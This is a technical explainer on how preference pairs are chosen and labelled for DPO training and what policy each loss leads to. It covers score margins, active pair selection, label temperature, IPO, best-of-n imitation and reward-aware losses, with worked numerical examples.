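| Rejected answer | Chosen: highest of 400 | Chosen: two standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| One below | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| At the mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
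| One above | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| Two above | 28.4 | – |

Xiao and colleagues paired the highest-scoring answer with different rejected answers. Rejecting an answer two standard deviations below the mean score, a position they call crucial, worked only slightly better than rejecting an average answer. Results fell sharply only when the rejected answer was the very worst or was also good.

Generating 200 samples per prompt to find the right rejected answer is impractical for most developers, so the team proposed instead using the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected answer and the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen one. With this rule, win rates rose for all four models as the number of samples per prompt grew from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200.

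The team describes the lowest-scoring of five answers as an effective proxy for the point two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, as the team assumes, the lowest of five is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and it is two or more below only about 11 per cent of the time. The proxy's success is therefore not evidence that the exact point matters. Both that success and the table fit a simpler explanation, that the rejected answer should be ordinary or weak but not the strangest of several hundred.

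Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure of the extremes to overfitting. They argue that a very large score gap saturates the DPO loss, leaving little to learn. But the judge's scores do not appear in the loss. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that every pair therefore starts with the same weight, whatever its score gap.

Saturation can still come later, if the model quickly learns to tell the two answers apart. That would fit the training loss, which was lowest when the highest-scored answer was paired with the lowest-scored one. The worst of 200 answers is probably often a rare failure, such as a garbled or off-topic reply, and a model can learn to avoid it without learning much about the difference between a good answer and a mediocre one. An extreme score is also more likely to be a mistake by the judge.

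### Do larger margins help?

Xiao and colleagues found that small margins gave poor results, but other work has recommended them. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, trace the disagreement to two meanings of "margin", under which the same pair can look valuable or useless. The explicit margin is the difference in the judge's scores, and a large one suggests that the label is reliable. The implicit margin is the difference in the policy's implicit rewards, and a small one suggests that the policy has not yet learned the comparison.

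Huang and colleagues combine the two margins by subtracting the size of the implicit margin from the size of the explicit one. A pair ranks highly if the explicit margin, from the judge, is large and the implicit margin, from the policy, is small. They kept the top 40 per cent of an existing set of ArmoRM-scored pairs and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on them. The combined measure gave better results than either margin alone or a random 40 per cent.

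The measure ignores which answer the policy prefers. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model favoured a wrong answer by 6.2 and the policy favoured the right one by 5.5. Subtracting the sizes of these margins gives 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3, so the filter would probably skip this mislabelled pair. It would do the same if the reward model were right and the policy badly wrong, an error that training should correct. At the start of ordinary DPO, all implicit margins are zero, so the measure ranks pairs by the scores alone.

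*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* reports that the minimum score margin between paired answers had little effect on the trained model's win rate. The 2024 experiments trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in three rounds with the DPO loss. In each round, GPT-4o rated the model's answers and one of its own from 0 to 6. Any answer rated 5 or more could be the chosen answer, and the team paired it with every answer that scored lower by at least the minimum margin. Raising that margin from 1 to 5 cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6 and 39.0 per cent. The team trained each setting only once, so the small differences may be noise.

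This result need not conflict with the 34.63 per cent that Xiao and colleagues got from a small margin, because the two studies tested different things. Even at a minimum margin of 1, the chosen answers here averaged 5.78 and the rejected ones 3.70, a gap of about 2 points on a 6-point scale, so none of the runs used mostly close pairs. In Xiao and colleagues' small-margin pairs, the rejected answer was better than roughly five in six of the model's own answers. Training on such pairs makes the model less likely to give good answers, which may have hurt performance more than the small gap did.

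Ignoring the ratings had a larger effect than changing the threshold. In a separate set of runs, the usual selection rule gave a length-corrected win rate of 43.9 per cent. The rate fell to 35.2 per cent when the team always used GPT-4o's answer as the chosen one, even if GPT-4o had rated the model's answer higher. Without the length correction, both rules gave about 42 per cent, so the size of the effect depends on how well the correction works.

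### Choosing pairs before scoring everything

Pairing the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored one requires a score for every answer. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of choosing two answers first and having the judge label only those two. Each prompt had 30 answers from 30 open models. A small network predicted each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that prediction, and a selection rule used both to pick a pair. After the judge labelled a batch of pairs, the team retrained the network on all the labels so far.

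Two of their rules are meant to pair answers that differ greatly in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, given the network's uncertainty. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws random quality estimates from the network's range of uncertainty and picks the answer with the highest estimate, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. The team compared these rules with simpler ones and with methods from research on *duelling bandits*, which try to find the best option through pairwise comparisons. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on each dataset with DPO and averaged its scores on four benchmarks. Before this training, the model averaged 0.506.

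| Selection rule | Answers judged per prompt | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 2 | 0.046 |
| Highest of four against a random other | 4 | 0.036 |
| Highest against lowest of 30 | 30 | 0.111 |
| Double Thompson sampling (a bandit method) | 2 | 0.023 |
| DRTS | 2 | 0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 |
| Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | 0 | 0.137 |

The bandit methods did worse than random choice because they were good at their original task of finding strong answers. They compared these with other strong answers, which left little difference to learn from. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 pairs chosen at random. This reduces the amount of judging needed, but all 30 models still had to write answers.

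The method in the last row of the table uses no judge and always chooses the large model's answer over the small model's. Most of its lead comes from AlpacaEval 2. The lead disappeared when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related methods, IPO and SimPO, so they recommend it less for general use.

Pairing the highest-scored answer with the lowest worked well here, but in *Finding the Sweet Spot* the results got worse with larger samples. Sample size could explain much of the difference. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 30 is on average about 2.0 standard deviations below the mean, almost exactly the position Xiao and colleagues recommend, and the lowest of 200 is about 2.7 below. The source of the answers also matters, because the worst of 30 answers from different models may be a typical answer from a small model, while the worst of 200 from one model is unusually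 bad for that model.

### Separating kinds of comparison

Two answers can differ in score for more than one reason. A mathematical solution, for example, may score badly because it takes the wrong approach or because it makes a slip in the right one. If a pair contains a poor approach carried out well and a good approach carried out badly, the label does not show whether the approach or the execution accounts for the preference. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) divides training into two phases to avoid this problem.

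For each of 450 problems, the researchers prompted a model to try eight strategies, such as working backwards from the goal. A language model scored each solution on correctness, efficiency and coherence. In the first phase, they paired the best solution with each of the other seven, which gave 3,150 pairs with an average score margin of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second phase, they paired solutions that used the same strategy, usually an original and a repaired version of it, and deliberately mixed large and small margins. Of these 2,680 pairs, 45 per cent had margins of at least 0.30 and 25 per cent had margins below 0.15.

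An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model's accuracy on held-out problems from DeepMath, one of the three problem sets used in training, rose from 64.2 to 66.1 per cent after the first phase and to 69.8 per cent after the second. The second phase added repaired solutions as well as a new selection rule, so these figures don't show how much the separation itself contributed.

Mohsin and colleagues argue that using every pair would create conflicting signals, because a middling strategy would be chosen in one pair and rejected in another. But preferring A over B and B over C is consistent with a single ranking. A better reason to leave pairs out is that, if the aim is to pick the best strategy, pairs that rank the sixth against the seventh add little.

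Their use of small margins can also be reconciled with the earlier results. A gap of 0.1 may reflect a single corrected step when one solution is a repaired copy of the other, whereas the same gap between two unrelated answers could easily be noise.

### From scores to comparison frequencies

Because DPO trains only on pairs, many different weights can produce the same training data. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show that changing a weight alters the set of pairs only when two answers swap places in the ranking. In the apple-tree example, pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest gives A over D for any helpfulness weight between 0.50 and 0.79. Below 0.50 the pair becomes C over D, and above 0.79 it becomes A over C. Raising the weight from 0.6 to 0.75 would change every composite score but have no effect on training for this prompt.

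Cieślak and Łubiński also found that the best formula for picking one answer is not always the best for building pairs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an engineering task in which a design had to be feasible and have the right mass. Every run used the same pool of designs, the same scoring model and 4,000 pairs. When they ranked designs by a plain sum of the two scores, 13 per cent of the trained model's designs met both requirements, compared with 31 per cent when they made feasibility a strict condition in the ranking.

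They then built pairs using the weight that had worked best for picking a single design out of 16. With a model trained on these pairs, picking the best of 16 designs succeeded 57 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the strict condition. A pair depends on the bottom of the ranking as well as the top, and a weight tuned to find the best answer may rank the rest badly.

The selection rule also determines how often each comparison appears. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a prompt, and one of them has the policy's median score for that prompt. If the developer pairs only the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, this answer has a 1/8 chance of being the best of the four and a 1/8 chance of being the worst, so it is left out of training three times out of four. If the developer uses every pair, it always appears in three pairs, and on average it wins as many as it loses.

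Pairing the highest-scoring answer with a random other answer is less balanced, because an answer has to score better than about 63 per cent of what the policy writes before it is chosen more often than rejected. Somewhat above-average answers are therefore mostly rejected, even though every label agrees with the composite score. A real model cannot fit every comparison perfectly, so the most frequent comparisons have the most influence on what it learns.

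## What would the trained model optimise under ideal conditions?

If the policy can fit every comparison exactly and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the composite score as the reward, DPO leads to the policy that maximises the intended objective. That policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the composite score.

### The best policy

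Both parts of the intended objective, the expected composite score and the KL penalty, are averages over the policy's own answers, so they combine into one:

E[ s(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

Now define a new distribution over answers to the prompt,

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( s(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x), the *partition function*, is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp( s(x, y) / β ) over all possible answers. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

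s(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this for s turns the objective for the prompt into

β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π\* )

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π\* are identical, so π\* is the unique best policy. Rafailov and colleagues give this derivation and credit the formula to earlier work. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, instead derives the formula using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1.

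For the apple-tree answers, with a reference probability of one quarter each, the best policies are:

| Answer | Composite score | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

A very large β would keep the policy close to the reference, and a β near zero would put almost all the probability on A. At β = 0.1, the best policy scores 0.61 on the intended objective, against 0.56 for the reference policy and 0.55 for a policy that always answers A.

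B scores above the group's average of 0.56, yet at β = 0.1 its probability falls slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24. An answer gains probability only if its score exceeds β log Z(x), which is 0.606 here. As β shrinks, this threshold rises towards the top score, so fewer answers gain probability.

Z(x) is easy to compute with four answers. For a language model, it would be a sum over every text the model could write, so a developer cannot apply the formula directly.

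### From the best policy to the DPO loss

DPO avoids computing Z(x) by working with differences between answers. The first term in the score formula above is the answer's implicit reward under the best policy. At β = 0.1, this is +0.084 for A and −0.226 for D. The difference is 0.31, equal to the margin between their composite scores, although neither reward equals its answer's composite score. The other term, β log Z(x), is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels.

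Substituting the implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( β log[ π\*(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ] − β log[ π\*(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ] )

This equation links the labels directly to the best policy, without a score or a partition function. DPO looks for that policy by substituting the trainable policy π for π\* and choosing the π that makes the observed labels most probable. This is the same as minimising the DPO loss, which is the average negative log probability of the labels. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for complete rankings of several answers, though Lambert notes that developers use it far less.

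The same result has a convenient form in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities:

log-odds of A against D = reference log-odds + 0.31 / β

The reference log-odds are zero here, so at β = 0.1 the trained model's log-odds of A over D are 3.1, which makes A about 22 times as likely as D.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to argue that DPO and reinforcement learning share an objective only under a condition on the reference policy. If the reference policy made D 50 times as likely as A, a 22-fold increase in A's odds relative to D would still leave D more than twice as likely. A developer who expects training to make A the more common answer could therefore be wrong.

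But as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty is also more likely to produce D in such a case, so this doesn't show that the two methods have different objectives. The derivation of DPO doesn't require the better answer to be more likely, so the two optima are still the same when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Yang and colleagues propose adding constraints that favour the preferred answer, which changes the objective. A lower β or a better starting model would also help.

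### One factor per criterion

When the composite is a weighted sum, the exponential splits into a product. With weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and criterion scores r₁, r₂ and so on, the best policy is

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( w₁r₁ / β ) · exp( w₂r₂ / β ) · …

where ∝ means "proportional to". Each criterion contributes one factor. These are the factors for the apple-tree answers at β = 0.1:

| Answer | Helpfulness factor | Accuracy factor | Product | Probability |
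|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 299 | 3.3 | 992 | 0.58 |
| B | 37 | 11 | 403 | 0.24 |
| C | 6.0 | 45 | 270 | 0.16 |
| D | 20 | 2.2 | 45 | 0.03 |

Helpfulness makes A about 49 times as likely as C, and accuracy makes it about 13 times less likely. Overall, the policy gives A, the confident, error-filled plan, 3.7 times as often as C, the fully correct answer.

A theorem in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) expresses the same policy as a combination of policies trained on single criteria. Suppose a developer trained one policy for helpfulness alone and another for accuracy alone, with the same reference policy and β. If the weights add up to 1, the best policy for the composite is proportional to the product of the two policies, each raised to the power of its weight. In principle, the developer could train the two policies once and choose the weights later.

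This combination can make an answer more likely than either specialist would. At β = 0.1, the helpfulness policy would answer A 96 per cent of the time, and the accuracy policy would answer C 97 per cent of the time. Each would give B about 3 per cent of the time, but the combined policy gives it 24 per cent of the time, because taking the product greatly reduces the probability of any answer that one specialist almost rules out.

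DPO can also reach this optimum using labels for only one criterion and reward estimates for the others. *Beyond One-Preference-for-All* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a loss that takes the difference in implicit reward between two answers, subtracts the weighted difference on the other criteria, and divides by the labelled criterion's weight. If the labels were for accuracy, the result for A and D at the optimum would be (0.31 − 0.6 × 0.45) / 0.4 = 0.10, which is A's lead in accuracy.

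### Scales and constants

The factors depend on the weights only through the ratio of each weight to β, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β. At β = 0.1, doubling both weights would raise A's probability from 0.58 to 0.81, the value in the table for β = 0.05.

A value of β therefore means little unless the scale of the scores is known. Converting scores from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of 1 to 5 makes every gap four times as large, which has the same effect as dividing β by four. The *HelpSteer2* weights add up to 1.9, so they tilt the policy nearly twice as strongly as they would if rescaled to add up to 1.

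Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the Bradley–Terry probabilities nor the best policy. If a lenient judge raised the composite score of all four apple-tree answers by 0.2, every factor and Z(x) would be multiplied by exp(2), and the two changes would cancel. The pairs therefore contain no information about absolute quality, so four poor answers give the same training signal as four excellent ones with the same gaps.

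Normalising the composite within each group means subtracting the group's mean, which has no effect, and dividing by its standard deviation, which amounts to using a different β for each prompt. The apple-tree composites have a standard deviation of 0.11, so dividing by it would make every gap almost nine times as large. At β = 0.1, A would then get more than 99.9 per cent of the probability.

### What DPO needs to reach this policy

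The most demanding condition is that the labels must be sampled using the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the composite scores, so that A is preferred over D in 57.7 per cent of draws and B over C in only 51 per cent.

The model can learn how much better A is than D only because some labels favour D. If a share p of the labels favours A and the policy's implicit rewards predict a share q, the average loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is lowest when q equals p. Training therefore widens the gap between the implicit rewards of A and D only until the predicted share reaches 57.7 per cent, which corresponds to a gap of 0.31.

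Shares this close to one half are hard to estimate. With 100 labels for A and D, the standard error on the log-odds of 3.1 would be about 2, and reducing it to 0.3 would take about 4,000. A developer who already has the scores can avoid this noise by including each pair in both orders and weighting each order's loss by that order's probability.

The comparisons must also link all the answers. Labels for A and D alone would fix the ratio between their probabilities but leave B and C undetermined. Comparing A with B, B with C and C with D would be enough, because the three margins of 0.09, 0.04 and 0.18 add up to the 0.31 between A and D. How often each pair appears doesn't matter, because the same policy fits every pair.

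The reference policy must also give every answer some probability, because no score can raise a probability of zero. Zhao notes that language models rarely assign an exact zero, but the probability of a whole answer can be extremely small. Suppose a perfect apple-tree answer scored 1.0 but had a reference probability of one in a million. At β = 0.1, the best policy would still give A about 11,000 times as often as the apple-tree answer.

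Finally, the policy must be able to represent the result, and training must reach it. A table with a separate entry for each answer could represent the result, but a neural network might not be able to, because it shares its parameters across all prompts.

The second requirement can fail in a way that reverses the usual effect of β. By the formula, a smaller β should always move the policy further from the reference. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on the HelpSteer3 preference data with several values of β and a fixed learning rate. The final KL per token was 0.54 at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but close to zero at the smallest values of β.

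This happens because β also multiplies the size of each training step. The initial gradients were proportional to β to within about 2 per cent over a 20-fold range, so the model hardly learned when β was very small. These values are far below the default of 0.1 that Rafailov and colleagues used, and the runs used plain gradient descent. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, partly hides the effect, but the effect reappears when β is small enough. Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss with the same optimum but without this direct link between β and step size.

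### Label temperature

The Bradley–Terry model assumes a particular amount of randomness in the labels, and a developer can change it by dividing the score difference by a *label temperature* τ:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( [ s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂) ] / τ )

The temperature τ here is separate from the one that controls randomness when a model writes text. As τ rises, the higher-scoring answer wins less consistently and labels become closer to coin tosses. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition to simulate noisy labellers. Doubling τ is equivalent to halving every difference in quality, so a labeller who got a pair right 90 per cent of the time would get it right 75 per cent of the time.

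DPO has no means of detecting the temperature. It fits implicit rewards to the label frequencies, so their differences become the composite differences divided by τ. The policy it reaches is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( s(x, y) / (τβ) )

Only the product τβ matters, so the way a developer draws labels affects the strength of optimisation as much as β does. These are the results for the apple-tree answers with β fixed at 0.1:

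| Label temperature τ | Labels favouring A over D | Log-odds of A against D | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.9% | 1.55 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 57.7% | 3.1 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 65.0% | 6.2 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 31 | over 0.999 |

Under Kruzhilov's correction, the β in the DPO loss should equal the KL coefficient of the intended objective divided by the noise scale of the labels, τ. The usual formulation sets τ to 1. If the labels were drawn at τ = 0.1, a developer who wants a KL coefficient of 0.1 would need β = 1 in the loss.

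The rule is easy to apply when the developer draws the labels from known scores, but when people or a judge model compare answers directly, nobody sets the temperature. If a judge preferred A to D 90 per cent of the time, the implied τ would be about 0.14, and DPO with β = 0.1 would train the model towards log-odds of 22 instead of 3.1.

Labels that always favour the higher score correspond to a temperature of zero. Rafailov and colleagues used such labels in their own test of how well DPO optimises a known reward. GPT-2-large wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 film-review openings, and a classifier scored how positive they were. The team built all six pairs from each set of four and labelled the more positive text in each pair as preferred. At every level of KL, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO had access to the classifier's scores. This comparison does not show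 whether a given β produced the policy in the formula.

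## What changes when the higher score always wins?

In most pipelines, the answer with the higher composite score is always labelled as chosen. A lead of 0.04 and a lead of 0.31 then produce the same kind of pair, so the training data show which answer scored higher but not by how much. Because the intended objective depends on the size of the lead, DPO with hard labels optimises for a different policy from the one the developer wanted.

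### Only the order survives

Suppose a second judge gives the apple-tree answers composite scores of 0.69, 0.68, 0.39 and 0.38, instead of 0.69, 0.60, 0.56 and 0.38. The order from A to D is the same, so pairing the highest with the lowest still gives A over D, and using every pair still gives the same six labels. But the best policy changes considerably. At β = 0.1, the best policy for the original scores gives A 58 per cent of the time, B 24 and C 16. For the second judge's scores, it gives A 50 per cent of the time, B 45 and C only about 2. A method that learns from the hard labels alone cannot recover this difference, because both sets of scores produce the same labels.

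Any strictly increasing transformation of the composite score, such as taking its logarithm or multiplying it by ten, leaves every hard label unchanged. Doubling every weight therefore doesn't change the labels, although it would act like halving β under the intended objective.

Requiring a minimum margin restores a little information about the distance between scores. With a threshold of 0.10, the pair B over C would pass the filter under the second judge's scores but not under the original ones. DPO still doesn't use the size of the score gap for pairs that pass.

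### A loss with no minimum

The DPO loss for a pair depends on h, the change in the log-odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one from their value under the reference policy. The difference between the two implicit rewards is βh, and the loss is −log σ(βh).

With sampled labels, the average loss for A and D reaches its minimum of 0.68 at βh = 0.31 and rises to 1.32 at βh = 3. With hard labels, A wins every time, so the loss only falls as βh grows, from 0.55 at βh = 0.31 to 0.05 at βh = 3 and 0.00005 at βh = 10. It never reaches a minimum because, under the Bradley–Terry model, only an infinite difference in reward makes a win certain.

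If the apple-tree developer trained on all six pairs, the loss would approach zero only as A became infinitely more likely than B, B than C, and C than D. In that limit, the model would always give A among these four answers, which is the collapse the KL penalty was meant to prevent. At β = 0.1, that policy scores slightly lower on the intended objective than the untrained reference policy.

### Where the probability can go

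Training can have a worse outcome than a policy that always gives A, because the loss depends only on the ratio between two probabilities. For a single pair in which A is preferred to D, a policy that gives A 90 per cent of the time and D 0.09 per cent of the time has the same loss as one that gives A 0.1 per cent of the time and D 0.0001 per cent. The second policy almost always gives other answers, and the loss doesn't depend on what they are.

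Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, assuming that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each answer. For any β above zero, a policy then minimises the DPO loss if the probability of every rejected answer tends to zero and every chosen answer has some probability above zero, however small. Some optimal policies therefore almost never produce any chosen answer and place nearly all their probability on text that is not in the training data.

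The first assumption, that no answer appears in more than one pair, holds in the common practice of pairing only the highest-scored and lowest-scored answers to each prompt. Using every pair would break the assumption but would help only partly. A would then have to dominate B, C and D, but training would still not constrain answers outside the group.

β does not change the destination, although it is the coefficient that is supposed to keep the policy near the reference. It affects how quickly the policy gets there. To bring the loss for a pair down to 0.01, training has to move the log-odds by 9.2 at β = 0.5 and by 46 at β = 0.1. With the larger β, the loss flattens out sooner and the policy slows down closer to home, but it never has a reason to stop.

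The theorem describes which policies are optimal but doesn't show which ones training finds. To study training, Fisch and colleagues analysed a much simpler model that picks each word of an answer independently. They proved that each step of gradient descent on a pair lowers an upper bound on the chosen answer's probability. They also proved that training shifts probability towards text that repeats whichever word most distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one.

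DPO can make the chosen answer less likely even as its loss improves, as an example with a five-word vocabulary shows. Suppose the chosen answer is "cut above the bud" and the rejected one is "cut below the bud". Training raises the weight of "above", lowers that of "below" and leaves the weights of the other three words unchanged. The probability of the chosen answer starts at 0.0016 and rises slightly at first. But once the log-weight of "above" has risen by 2 and that of "below" has fallen by 2, the chosen answer's probability is down to 0.0006, while that of "above above above above" has reached 0.24. The DPO loss still falls throughout, because the chosen answer keeps becoming more likely relative to the rejected one and is now 55 times as likely.

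A real language model uses context and is unlikely to fail so crudely, but a milder form of this failure occurs. When NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B with DPO in 2024, the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers both fell steadily as the gap between them grew, even when the chosen answers were good. The team added a small imitation loss on the chosen answers to keep their probability from falling.

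### A finite target for every pair

One remedy is to replace the endless slope with a target. Identity preference optimisation, or IPO, which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the loss

( h − 1/(2β) )²

This loss is lowest when the log-odds have moved by exactly 1/(2β), and it rises if they move further. At β = 0.1, the target is 5 for both A over D and B over C.

When several pairs share answers, the targets conflict. If A is 5 ahead of B and B is 5 ahead of C, then A is 10 ahead of C, not 5. IPO settles on a least-squares compromise, and when the pairs are random draws from the reference policy, that compromise has a simple form. Write g(y) for the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), and p(y) for the probability that y outscores a random answer from the reference policy, counting a tie as half. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero makes g(y), measured from its mean, equal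 to the average target over all of y's opponents. The target is +1/(2β) when y wins and −1/(2β) when it loses, so the average is (2p(y) − 1)/(2β). Therefore

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( p(y) / β )

This is the formula for the ideal policy, with the composite score replaced by the answer's percentile. Answer A scores higher than three of the four equally likely answers and ties with itself, so its percentile is 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875.

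| Answer | Composite score | Percentile | Intended policy, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.242 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.875 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.56 | 0.375 | 0.16 | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.38 | 0.125 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.03 |

The composite scores fall in steps of 0.09, 0.04 and 0.18, while the percentiles fall in equal steps of 0.25. No choice of β can make the percentile steps proportional to the score steps. The last column sets β so that A leads D by the intended amount, but this makes B 2.8 times as likely as C instead of 1.5 times.

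Percentiles also depend on how often the reference policy produces each answer. If it produced D 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, C's lead over D would grow from 0.25 to 0.40 and A's lead over B would shrink to 0.10, even though no answer had become better or worse.

Still, maximising the percentile is sensible for some purposes. A policy's average percentile is its *win rate* against the reference policy, the share of comparisons in which its answer scores higher. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) show in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that tilting the reference policy exponentially by the percentile gives the highest possible win rate for a given KL. So IPO on random pairs has a clear objective, but it counts a narrow win as much as a large one. Gui et al. acknowledge that win rate is the wrong goal when scores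 have an absolute meaning.

IPO's result also changes with the choice of pairs, even when all the labels agree. At β = 0.1, training on A over B, B over C and C over D puts A 15 ahead of D in log-odds. Adding the other three pairs cuts the lead to 7.5, and training on A over D alone gives 5. Fisch and colleagues point out that this is odd, since another win for A over D ought to strengthen the case for A. Under ideal conditions, DPO with sampled labels would reach the same policy from any linked set of pairs.

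### Imitating best-of-n

Developers seldom use random pairs. They more often take the best and worst of n answers, and Gui and colleagues worked out an IPO-style target for that case. Their goal is the *best-of-n* policy, the distribution that results from sampling n answers from the reference policy and keeping the highest-scored one. If Q(y) is the share of the reference policy's answers that score below y, and exact ties are negligible, this distribution is

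π(y|x) = n · Q(y)ⁿ⁻¹ · π₀(y|x)

because any of the n samples could be y, and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Like IPO's target, it depends only on the order of the scores.

Best-of-n sampling has a win rate of n/(n + 1) against the reference policy. The best of n answers loses to a new answer from the reference policy only if the new one is the best of all n + 1, which happens one time in n + 1. The KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 4, the win rate is 80 per cent and the KL is 0.64. For n = 8, they are 89 per cent and 1.20. Gui and colleagues compared these win rates with the highest possible at the same KL and found that they fall short by less than one percentage point, with the largest gap at n = 2.

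Ties matter because there are only four possible answers, and *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact formula that accounts for them. Best-of-4 sampling from the apple-tree policy returns A 68 per cent of the time, B 25 per cent, C 6 per cent and D 0.4 per cent.

To train a model towards the best-of-n policy, Gui and colleagues calculated how far apart that policy puts the best and worst of n samples. Under it, the log-ratio g(y) is log n + (n − 1) log Q(y). The average of log Q is −1/n for the best sample and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. The average gap is therefore

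(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

which is 5.5 for n = 4 and 18.15 for n = 8. This number replaces 1/(2β) in the IPO loss, so the developer has no β to tune.

The loss's minimiser only approximates the best-of-n policy. The constant equals that policy's average gap, but the gap varies from pair to pair, and the squared loss pulls every pair towards the constant. With n = 2, the best and worst answers are just a random pair, so the minimiser is the percentile policy from the previous section, which has a win rate of 65.7 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent for the best-of-2 policy. This difference is small in practice. A larger problem is that the loss, like DPO's, can fall while both answers become less likely. Gui and colleagues therefore add an imitation loss on the best answers, whose minimiser is exactly the best-of-n policy, and call the combination BoNBoN.

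BoNBoN was tested in 2024 on Pythia-2.8B with a dialogue task and a summarisation task, using the best and worst of eight samples. An existing reward model stood in for the true preferences. BoNBoN reached high win rates with little change in answer length, whereas the DPO and IPO runs with similar win rates nearly doubled the average length. Neither the imitation term nor the other half of the loss did as well alone.

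A second test was less favourable to BoNBoN. Amini and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and looked at which runs offered the best trade-offs between win rate and KL. BoNBoN accounted for 4 per cent of those runs, DPO for 42 per cent and their own method, which uses reinforcement learning to approach the best-of-n policy, for 50 per cent. DPO had six reviews per prompt and BoNBoN only two, so the comparison reflects the amount of data as much as the loss.

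### Putting the score difference back

A developer who has composite scores can use the differences between them in training. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that many preference optimisation methods share one structure. Each minimises some measure of distance between the gap in implicit rewards, βh, and a target gap, which is infinite for DPO with hard labels.

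The table applies this to two apple-tree pairs, where m is the margin in composite score. The last two columns give the value of h that minimises each loss when the model trains on that pair alone, with β = 0.1.

| Method | Loss for one pair | A over D (m = 0.31) | B over C (m = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard labels | −log σ(βh) | no limit | no limit |
| DPO with an offset Δ | −log σ(βh − Δ) | no limit | no limit |
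| DPO, labels smoothed to 0.9 | −0.9 log σ(βh) − 0.1 log σ(−βh) | 22 | 22 |
| IPO | (h − 1/(2β))² | 5 | 5 |
| Reward distillation | (m − βh)² | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Soft labels, with γ = 1 | −σ(γm) log σ(βh) − σ(−γm) log σ(−βh) | 3.1 | 0.4 |

The intended objective calls for 3.1 and 0.4, so only the last two rows hit it.

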